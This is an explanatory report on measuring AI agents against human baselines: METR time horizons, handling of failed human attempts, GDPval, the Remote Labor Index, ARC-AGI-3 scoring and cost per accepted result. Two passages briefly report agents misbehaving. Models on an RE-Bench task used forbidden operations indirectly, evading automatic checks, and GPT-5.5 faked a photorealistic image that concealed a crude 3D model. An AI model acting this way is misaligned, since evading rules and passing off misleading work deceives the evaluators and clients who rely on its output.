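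Checking a submission is easy when the goal is a faster script, because anyone can time it. Ordinary code is harder to check. The METR maintainers who graded fixes to their own repository took an average of 3.5 minutes per submission. At that rate, checking eight submissions takes 28 minutes, longer than the 20 minutes or less the maintainers needed to do five of the six jobs themselves. The scaling law task in RE-Bench is harder still, because checking an answer takes a training run far larger than the rules allow. Only an evaluator with the answer key can pick the best of several submissions, and a real researcher doesn't have one.

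### Whether contractors may use AI

METR's original study let contractors use AI tools on RE-Bench tasks but not on HCAST tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the tools may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench, and those scores set the threshold that agents have to reach.

With AI assistants banned, the baseline measures what people can do unaided and remains comparable over the years. But the ban makes the comparison less realistic, because many programmers now work with an assistant, which changes how they approach a task. Without one, they may be slower than they are at work, so an agent could look better against them than it would if they were working normally.

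When people are allowed to use AI tools, the comparison tests whether a person adds anything to the tool. The AppSci-Bench participants had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and a soft limit of four hours. The agent scored below the better of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either. In late 2026, at least on this small sample, people with an AI assistant still often outscored an agent working alone, but the result doesn't show how either person would have done without help.

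A human baseline set with AI tools also goes out of date as the tools improve. The RE-Bench experts had access to 2024 AI assistants. A contractor who handed the tasks to Claude Opus 4.6 today could expect to reach the old human average almost every time. If evaluators used that contractor's results as a new baseline, they would largely be comparing one AI system with another.

Bans are also hard to enforce. METR reviews its recordings of contractors by hand and discards attempts in which someone used forbidden AI tools. A screen recording won't show a second device, though, and METR's bonuses for success and speed give contractors a reason to cheat. Agents break rules too. On the RE-Bench task that forbids certain operations, models sometimes used them indirectly in ways automatic checks could not detect, although Kwa and colleagues say this did not meaningfully affect their results.

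Evaluators who can afford it could hire two groups of similar people and allow only one to use AI tools. The group without AI tools would be a stable baseline for measuring progress, and the group with them would show whether an agent can match people as they now work.

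## Turning human attempts into a task length

Suppose four contractors attempt a task. Three succeed, after 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the fourth gives up. METR has to turn these attempts into a single task length before it can use the task to measure an agent's time horizon. Its rules are simple, but other reasonable rules would produce different lengths and therefore different time horizons.

### From several attempts to one time

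METR first sets aside the failed attempt. On HCAST tasks, an attempt succeeds if it reaches a target score, and Kwa and colleagues hold agents to the same target. METR then takes the *geometric mean* of the successful times, which means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root:

(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4 hours

The ordinary average of the three times is 4 hours 40 minutes. The geometric mean is less sensitive to one very slow person. If the slowest contractor had taken 32 hours instead of 8, the ordinary average would rise to 12 hours 40 minutes, but the geometric mean only to about 6 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean also fits the rest of the method, which treats the step from one hour to two as equal to the step from four hours to eight. METR's Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

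The RE-Bench tasks are an exception, since METR gives all of them a fixed length of eight hours.

Most task lengths are based on attempts by very few people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and puts the typical number of human attempts per task at about four, including failures.

### From task lengths to a time horizon

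METR ran the agent eight times on each task in the original study and now runs it six times. An agent that succeeds in five of six runs has a success rate of 83% on that task. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen variants therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

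The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here P is the predicted chance of success, t is the task length, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the logarithms are base 2, each doubling of the task length adds β to the exponent, which lowers P. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A program finds the h and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures.

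For an agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives these predictions:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8, so β(log2 h − log2 t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by β, which is 0.6, gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than two hours, or about 24 minutes. That is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is consistent with the original study, where the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

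The same curve would put this agent's 99% horizon at about 36 seconds. METR does not publish horizons at that level. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

Even the 80% horizon is less of a separate measurement than it seems. METR (2026) acknowledges in its note on the method's limitations that a curve with two parameters cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. Suppose a new version of the agent in the table still succeeds on 77% of half-hour tasks but improves from 23% to 40% on eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points becomes flatter, so the 50% horizon rises from two hours to about four, but the 80% horizon falls from 24 minutes to 22, even though the agent hasn't got worse at anything.

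One remedy is to use the same β for every agent. Nguyen and Fithian found that this predicted held-out results better than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. But with a common β, every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so reporting both adds no information. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred curves also allow success to fall faster over some ranges of task length than others.

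METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single horizon because if the suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope will change little.

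### The attempts that METR leaves out

Nearly half of the human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed, so using only the successful ones discards a lot of evidence. For example, all four contractors who attempt one task might succeed in about four hours, while on another task one succeeds in four hours and three give up after eight. METR's rule gives both tasks a length of four hours, but the second is plainly harder for people.

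Contractors also tend to stop at about eight hours, which makes the problem worse for long tasks. Suppose five contractors would need 3, 6, 9, 12 and 24 hours to finish a task, but none works longer than eight. Only the first two succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is about 4 hours 15 minutes. If all five had worked until they finished, the geometric mean would have been about 8 hours 35 minutes. Counting only the successful attempts leaves out the slower contractors, which cuts the estimated task length roughly in half.

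*Survival analysis* is a standard statistical method for using unfinished attempts. It comes from medical studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends, so researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. Similarly, if a contractor stops after eight hours without finishing, the task would take that person more than eight hours. Such an observation is *censored*, meaning it gives only a lower bound on the time.

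The calculation finds the distribution of times that best fits both the successes and the abandoned attempts. The example here assumes that the logarithms of people's times follow a bell curve, and that three contractors succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours while a fourth gives up. If the fourth gave up after eight hours, the best estimate of the typical time rises from 4 hours to about 5.3. If the fourth gave up after one hour, the estimate stays very close to 4, because nearly everyone would need more than an hour anyway.

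Survival analysis partly answers METR's objection that many failures have nothing to do with the task. When an environment breaks after an hour, the attempt still shows that the contractor needed more than an hour, and the analysis counts this as weak evidence of the task's length.

But the method also assumes that people who stop would have needed about as much additional time as those who kept working. This is doubtful when contractors can choose to quit, because those who are stuck are more likely to quit. Some may lack a skill the task requires and would never finish. METR wants the time a qualified person needs, and the time spent by a contractor who could never do the task is little evidence of that. If every failure were counted as a slow success, the estimate would depend on the share of contractors able to do the task as well as on the task's length. The best figure probably lies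 between the success-only time and the survival estimate, and finding it would require knowing why each person stopped.

Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which makes agents' horizons too short. The direction of this bias is clearer than its size. Witkin complained of the opposite bias, arguing that slow, hourly-paid contractors had inflated the times.

### How much the human times matter

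ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tried to quantify these problems in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the human times, but this analysis includes it when estimating the horizons and the trend. AI wrote practically all of the code, which is public.

Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase of that size would raise METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to between about 6 hours 10 minutes and 7 hours 5 minutes. Both figures are well within METR's 95% interval for the model, which ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

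Contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of routine details. Correcting for this may roughly cancel the effect of counting their failed attempts. If METR removed a quarter of the human time and also counted the failures, its time horizons would be between 4% lower and 10% higher than they are now. This estimate is rough because the two corrections won't affect every task equally.

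Accounting for random error in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%. Chance overestimates and underestimates of task length largely cancel out across a couple of hundred tasks.

An error that shifts all the human times in the same direction is much more serious. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the shift were as large as the typical difference between people doing the same task, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. A model with a measured horizon of 12 hours could then have a true horizon of anything from about 5 to 28 hours. Hiring could easily cause such an error. If METR's contractors are much faster than the people a reader has in mind, collecting more data from the same contractors won't reveal the error.

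The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Even if counting failures raised o3's horizon by 47% and left GPT-2's unchanged, the doubling time between them would be only about 5% shorter.

METR may have given harder tasks to stronger contractors, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. METR staff matched people to tasks by hand, so it would have been natural for them to do this. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than average contractors would have needed, while those for short tasks would be about right. Recent models would then look less capable than they are, and the measured doubling time would be too long. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

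The reanalysis used METR's existing attempts, so it can't show what different contractors, or the same ones under different pay rules, would have done.

### Asking two workers to agree

For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, the benchmark of office tasks, Zhou and colleagues instead have two workers do each task without help from a language model, and the work has to pass a quality check. If one worker takes more than 1.3 times as long as the other, a third worker does the task as well.

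In the METR example, the times of 2, 4 and 8 hours all count, however far apart they are. Under the office benchmark's rule, two workers who took 2 and 4 hours would trigger a third attempt, because their times differ by more than a factor of 1.3. That threshold is strict enough that about four pairs in five would exceed it if office workers varied as much as METR's contractors seem to, taking the factor of 2.3 as one standard deviation. Office workers' times may well vary less, since employers give this kind of task to junior staff.

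The stricter rule makes sense for Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, which compares human time with an agent's computing bill task by task, so an inaccurate time makes that task's comparison wrong. METR combines its task lengths in one curve, so an inaccurate length for one task has a limited effect.

They also have less trouble with failed attempts. Before including a task, they asked three senior experts whether people could do it under normal working conditions, and kept it only if at least two said yes. The median task takes about two hours and the longest 8.35 hours, so nearly all fit into a working day.

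Two workers from the same labour pool can agree on a wrong time because both are slow for the same reason, and a third worker from that pool would probably be slow too. The rule catches accidents, such as a worker misunderstanding the request or taking a long break, but not shared errors like the one that changed METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### Tasks that nobody has timed

Neither rule works for a task that takes weeks. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and doubts that many experienced programmers would take it on, since some would have to quit their jobs. A careful baseline would need several attempts, some of which would fail.

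METR can't build a long task by joining short ones. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A long task has to be one piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, which makes it expensive to time.

For some tasks, METR estimates the length from an expert's judgment or from the time taken by someone who was checking that the task worked. In the original study, 21 of 169 tasks (about 12%) had estimated lengths. In the later 228-task suite, the share was 29%, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Some of those tasks had human attempts, but too few successful ones for METR to rely on.

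METR's November 2026 update extends the scale further, adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of these added tasks as estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers difficulty estimation and baselining together in an appendix to the update, and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

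Using estimates is reasonable, since the alternative is to have no long tasks at all, but it changes what a horizon means. A one-hour horizon compares an agent with people who did hour-long tasks. If all the tasks near a 100-hour horizon have estimated lengths, that horizon compares the agent with an expert's guess at how long people would take.

Errors in these estimates would distort the recent trend much more than the long-run trend. Suppose METR labels a group of tasks as taking people 40 hours each when they would take 80. A model with a measured horizon of 40 hours would then have a true horizon of 80, which is one more doubling. That would raise the total since GPT-2, which had a two-second horizon, from about 16 doublings to 17, or 6%. It would raise the total since a model with a two-hour horizon from 4.3 doublings to 5.3, or 23%.

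### The latest horizons and their error bars

METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, when the original had become too easy for the best models. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, soon approached the limit of what the new suite could measure, too. Lee reports a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. The confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

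The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs much longer tasks that the agent usually fails, but the longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. The top of the interval is more than twice that length. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

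Small choices in the analysis also matter more at this end of the scale. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its *regularization*, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The correction probably explains why Becker's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is higher than the 12 hours on METR's chart.

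The last model METR added to that version of the chart was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that the model completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours. METR warned on the chart the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

The model's 80% horizon is easier to measure, because more of the tasks are near that length. Naam puts it at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the ratio from the original study still holds, the model's 50% horizon would be 16 to 24 hours.

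Some higher figures are extrapolated rather than measured by running agents on METR's tasks. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam explains that Todd based this on Anthropic's internal capability index, which resembles a general score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Among the models METR had measured, a rise of about five points in Epoch's score went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimate assumes that this relationship holds beyond the range METR could check.

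## Comparing success and quality with those of people

METR uses people's attempts to set the length of each task, but its time horizons don't measure how often people succeed at tasks of that length. An agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks might be at least as reliable as METR's contractors. Other scores compare agents with people directly, such as by how often each succeeds or whose work an expert prefers.

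### Scoring the contractors like a model

Kwa and colleagues fitted the contractors' successes and failures with the same kind of curve they use for models, and found a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected a figure closer to eight hours, because they paid people to spend up to that long on a task. They noted that, taken at face value, the result meant the best models would overtake people within seven months. OpenAI's o3 exceeded the contractors' horizon in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

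Kwa and colleagues think the contractors' 1.5-hour result is artificially low, because many of the failures seemed to come from pay rules that encouraged them to abandon hard tasks. The contractors' curve therefore partly measures how long people were willing to persist, unlike a model's curve, since an agent has no better-paid task to move on to.

### Where the success curves cross

The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with the contractors' success rate at each task length, rather than with a fixed 50%, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. If that trend continued to tasks of one working month (167 hours), the contractors would succeed at only about 7% of them. An agent that completed half of those tasks would be far more reliable than the contractors.

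The post therefore looks for the *human-relative horizon*, the task length at which the model and the contractors are equally reliable. The model succeeds more often than the contractors on tasks shorter than this and less often on longer ones.

The calculation is easier with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A logistic success curve becomes a straight line when log-odds are plotted against x, the base-2 logarithm of the task length in minutes:

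model: a − βx

contractors: a_h − β_h x

Here a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The two lines cross where they are equal:

a − βx = a_h − β_h x

x = (a − a_h) / (β − β_h)

The human-relative horizon is 2^x minutes, where x is the difference in a between GPT-5 and the contractors, divided by the difference in β. GPT-5 has an a of 4.1 and a β of 0.58, while the contractors have 2.55 and 0.39. So x is 1.55 divided by 0.19, or about 8.2, which gives a horizon of a little under five hours. The post's unrounded values give 269 minutes, or about 4.5 hours.

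| Task length | Contractors succeed | GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 66% |
| 2 hours | 46% | 52% |
| 4.5 hours | 35% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 28% | 26% |

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2.3 hours. On tasks that take between 2.3 and 4.5 hours, it fails more often than it succeeds, but the contractors fail even more often.

GPT-5's line is higher than the contractors' on short tasks but falls more steeply. If a later model's line falls less steeply, the crossing point moves quickly to longer tasks. Suppose a model's log-odds on a one-minute task are 1 higher than the contractors'. If its β is larger than theirs by 0.1, the lines cross after ten doublings, at about 17 hours. If its β is larger by 0.05, they cross after twenty doublings, at about two years. If the slopes are equal, the lines never cross, so the model is more reliable at every length and its human-relative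 horizon is infinite.

A model with an infinite horizon in this sense would still fail at nearly all very long tasks, and so would the contractors. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to matching the contractors' slope, which gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post's author warns against reading much into that number.

Human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model before Opus 4.5 in the analysis, compared with every 6.8 months for 50% horizons. The post forecast that models would beat the contractors at every task length by about September 2026. The fitted curve gives the contractors a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If properly motivated people would instead succeed 80% of the time, the forecast date moves only to April 2027.

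An individual model's horizon is much less stable, since a stronger human baseline cuts Opus 4.5's to 35.9 minutes. The post is right that a claim about human-level reliability needs human success rates, but METR's data cannot support a horizon this sensitive to the human baseline. Reporting human and model success rates side by side, at task lengths people have attempted, would be more informative.

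### Asking experts which work is better

Success rates need a rule for what counts as success, and much office work has no obvious one. For *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) instead asked experts to compare an agent's work with a professional's. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that involve mostly digital work, chosen from the nine largest sectors of the US economy.

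Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work and produced the human deliverables. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet and check it against international standards.

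The team used 220 of the tasks for the main results. A grader from the task's occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more deliverables without being told who had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For each model, the team generated three deliverables per task and had three graders judge each one.

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues left these signs in because removing them would have changed the work.

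Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human ones. It did particularly well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Opus 4.1's win rate as 14% on plain text and 48% on PowerPoint files. Graders may have rewarded polished slides, but the plain-text tasks came from different occupations, so the file format may not be the cause.

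*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. It won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. The chart on Epoch AI's page for the benchmark shows only wins by default, so the model's score can appear as either 60% or 74%.

Newer models are rated on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1,866, just ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full on 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1,856. In the version Brand and Burnham describe, an AI judge compared models only with each other. Ratings from such comparisons show which model does better work, but not whether that work is as good as a professional's.

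### What a 50% win rate means

A tie means the grader found the two deliverables equally good, but both may be unusable. Likewise, an agent can win with a poor report if the contractor's is worse.

Because ties count for both sides, a model equal to the experts would have a combined rate of wins and ties above the 50% that people often read as equality. Suppose two equally good professionals do the same tasks, and graders call 14% of the comparisons ties. Each professional wins 43%, so each has a combined rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% is therefore well above equality, though by 17 points rather than the 24 points measured from 50%. Opus 4.1's 47.6% was further below equality than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

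Disagreement between graders also pulls scores towards the middle. Human graders agreed 71% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two graders would agree about that often if each made a mistake in 18% of comparisons. At that error rate, a model whose work was always worse would still win 18% of its comparisons, and one whose work was always better would win only 82%. Some of the disagreement probably reflects taste rather than error, since graders could consider style and appearance.

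A win rate doesn't measure how badly the agent loses. A dull but correct report and one with invented figures can each count as one loss. For a firm that wants its invoices merged, the difference between those losses could matter more than the overall rate.

### Asking whether a client would accept the work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used a standard closer to that of an ordinary purchase. Their benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, has 240 projects, most of which freelancers had completed before the study. The team recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They also took some projects from elsewhere online and commissioned a few.

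Each project includes the brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's deliverable. The professionals reported a mean time of 28.9 hours and a mean price of $633. The medians were lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few very large projects raise the means. The projects include animated advertisements, product designs, floor plans, music and data analysis.

Three evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's. They reject the agent's if it satisfies the brief less well, or if it is so much worse that a reasonable client would not accept it. Otherwise it passes, whether or not it is better. The majority verdict decides each project, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

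Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy to reach when almost every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how consistently people judge borderline work, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents improve.

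At first, little of the agents' work was borderline. The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects, and the other five agents scored between 0.8% and 2.1%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. A common failure was a video far shorter than the client had requested, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

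The latest rates are much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published less than a year after the first results, gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The agents also had better conditions, since they could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs while a second agent criticised each draft. The increase therefore reflects both better models and better scaffolds.

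The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until it passed earlier models' work at the same rate as the humans did, then used it on newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, almost three times the share that human evaluators passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic view of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. An evaluator can catch this only by opening and visually inspecting the 3D file, which AI judges still do unreliably.

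### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of comparisons in GDPval, but passed on only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two benchmarks differ in several ways at once:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research and writing | Design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Source of tasks | Written by experts for the benchmark | Mostly past freelance projects |
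| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Evaluator's question | Which deliverable is better? | Would a reasonable client accept it? |
| Average time per judgment | Over an hour | 11 minutes |

The kind of work is probably the main reason. Mazeika and colleagues included only projects that people could easily evaluate in a web viewer, which ruled out back-end programming and left a lot of visual work, where agents were weak. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because of the models' poor vision. Even in the Remote Labor Index, the early successes included report writing and code for interactive charts, which are closer to GDPval's tasks.

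The test conditions also lowered scores at first, but they explain only a small part of the gap. Brand and Burnham report that the original agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. After the team extended the time and installed more programs, Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on the projects that had taken people longest, which is evidence against project length as an explanation.

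The Remote Labor Index's acceptance rule is not clearly stricter than GDPval's blind preference. A deliverable that meets the brief but looks slightly less polished than the professional's can pass in the Remote Labor Index, while a GDPval grader who noticed the difference could count it as a loss. Graders could measure how much the rule matters by applying both rules to the same deliverables, but neither team has published such a test.

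A firm choosing an agent will learn more from the benchmark whose tasks are more like its own. GDPval's tasks are closer to merging invoices, while those in the Remote Labor Index are closer to making an advertisement.

### Counting moves instead of minutes

Two workers can both succeed while one needs far more trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures this difference with simple computer games that come without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, which generally get harder.

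The score depends on the number of *actions*, meaning moves or clicks the player sends to the game. An agent's reasoning and any use of tools outside the game don't count. The system prompt at launch gave models the goal of winning, without mentioning the number of moves.

For the human baseline, the Foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. For each level, it used the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the Foundation used the higher of the two middle counts.

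An agent gets zero for a level it doesn't complete. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a scaffold for these games, gives the official formula for a completed level:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here h is the human number of actions and a is the agent's. Squaring the ratio h/a penalises inefficiency heavily. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The Foundation usually stops an agent after five times the human number of actions, when it could still earn at most 4%.

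Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 47%

A separate cap prevents an agent from making up for an unfinished level by playing early levels very efficiently. An agent that completes four of the five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%.

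When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Later that spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached a best score of 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

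The score barely reflects that lead over people. A level score reaches its maximum when an agent uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and a game can't score above 100%, so an agent that needs half as many actions as people scores about the same as one that needs 10% fewer.

The scaffold still made a large difference. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 98.6% with a scaffold that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize prefers the simpler scaffold for comparing models from different companies. The fuller scaffold seems fairer for comparisons with people, because people remember the reasoning behind their last move.

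The human baseline is lower than one might expect from the Foundation's statement that people can solve all the games. A game qualified if at least two of its ten testers finished every level, so a typical tester might well have failed. Each level's baseline also excluded people who gave up on it. Those who finished had little reason to save moves, since they earned the same $5 however many they used. They also had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, so trying something was often quicker than stopping to think. Astra, by contrast, could reason at length before each move without affecting its score.

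## What the baseline costs and what the work costs

Evaluators pay for a task's human baseline once and can reuse it for every model they test, but a client pays for each piece of work. The cost of the baseline limits which tasks evaluators can include in a benchmark, while the cost of the work determines whether a firm should hire a person or run an agent.

### Paying for the baseline

METR spent over $150,000 on baselining for its 2025 paper, as Kwa wrote in a comment on abstractapplic's post. This excludes its bounty programme and the technical set-up. If the money paid for all 558 attempts that Kwa and colleagues used from HCAST and RE-Bench, the cost was about $270 per attempt, or about $520 for each of the 286 successful ones.

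Kwa explained that error bars shrink with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the error bars would therefore require four times as many tasks and cost over $600,000 if the cost per task stayed the same.

Long tasks are especially expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants three successful attempts at a 40-hour task. Half of all contractors succeed, and everyone earns $100 an hour and works the full 40 hours. The evaluator needs six attempts on average:

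(3 / 0.5) × 40 hours × $100 = $24,000

A one-hour task on the same terms would cost $600. Some contractors would give up early, which would lower the total, but bonuses for success would raise it.

A 50% success rate is also optimistic for a task this long. Extending the curve fitted to METR's contractors to 40 hours gives a success rate of about 14%. At that rate, three successes would take more than 20 attempts and cost over $80,000 if everyone worked the full time. The cost of a baseline therefore rises faster than the length of the task.

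Because baselines cost this much and few people are free to take on weeks of work, METR relies on estimates from experts or testers for many of its long tasks. Kwa expected METR to change how it argues that models are safe before it could get baselines for every task.

Benchmarks that rely on expert judgment are expensive too. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that reviewing the tasks for GDPval cost about $566,000. This assumes 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, at each occupation's average wage. The estimate is rough because the 109 minutes is how long experts took to review a model's output, not a draft task. It also leaves out the time experts spent writing the tasks, so the true cost was probably higher.

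GDPval also needs new human grading for every model. Three graders judge each of three deliverables per task, which makes 1,980 comparisons across 220 tasks, each taking over an hour. At about $47 an hour, the average wage implied by the $566,000 estimate, grading one model would cost more than $90,000. The cost per model would be lower if graders ranked several models together. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore offer an automated grader, though they do not consider it a full substitute. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

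### From cost per attempt to cost per accepted result

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of human and AI labour on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The team, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hired three Upwork freelancers for each task. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less).

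Those models are now old, but the same difficulty arises with newer ones. The averages cover every task, including those the agents failed, and a client who needs a correct spreadsheet gets little from an incorrect one, even if it is cheap. Wang and colleagues report that agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's.

One correction is to divide the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a client needs 1/p attempts on average to get a success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to measure a model's efficiency. At an assumed success rate of 50%, the $2.39 agent would cost $4.78 per correct result, still less than a fifth of the freelancers' price.

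But the client also has to pay for checking every attempt, including the ones that turn out to be wrong:

cost per accepted result = (cost of attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

Suppose each check costs $10, which would buy 12 minutes from someone paid $50 an hour. The $2.39 agent then costs

($2.39 + $10) / 0.5 = $24.78

That is one cent less than the average freelancer charged. Of that amount, $20 goes to checking, so each accepted result would cost $20 even if the agent were free. The next table shows how the cost changes with other assumptions about checking and success.

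| Cost of each check | 25% succeed | 50% succeed | 75% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $9.56 | $4.78 | $3.19 | $2.66 |
| $5 | $29.56 | $14.78 | $9.85 | $8.21 |
| $10 | $49.56 | $24.78 | $16.52 | $13.77 |
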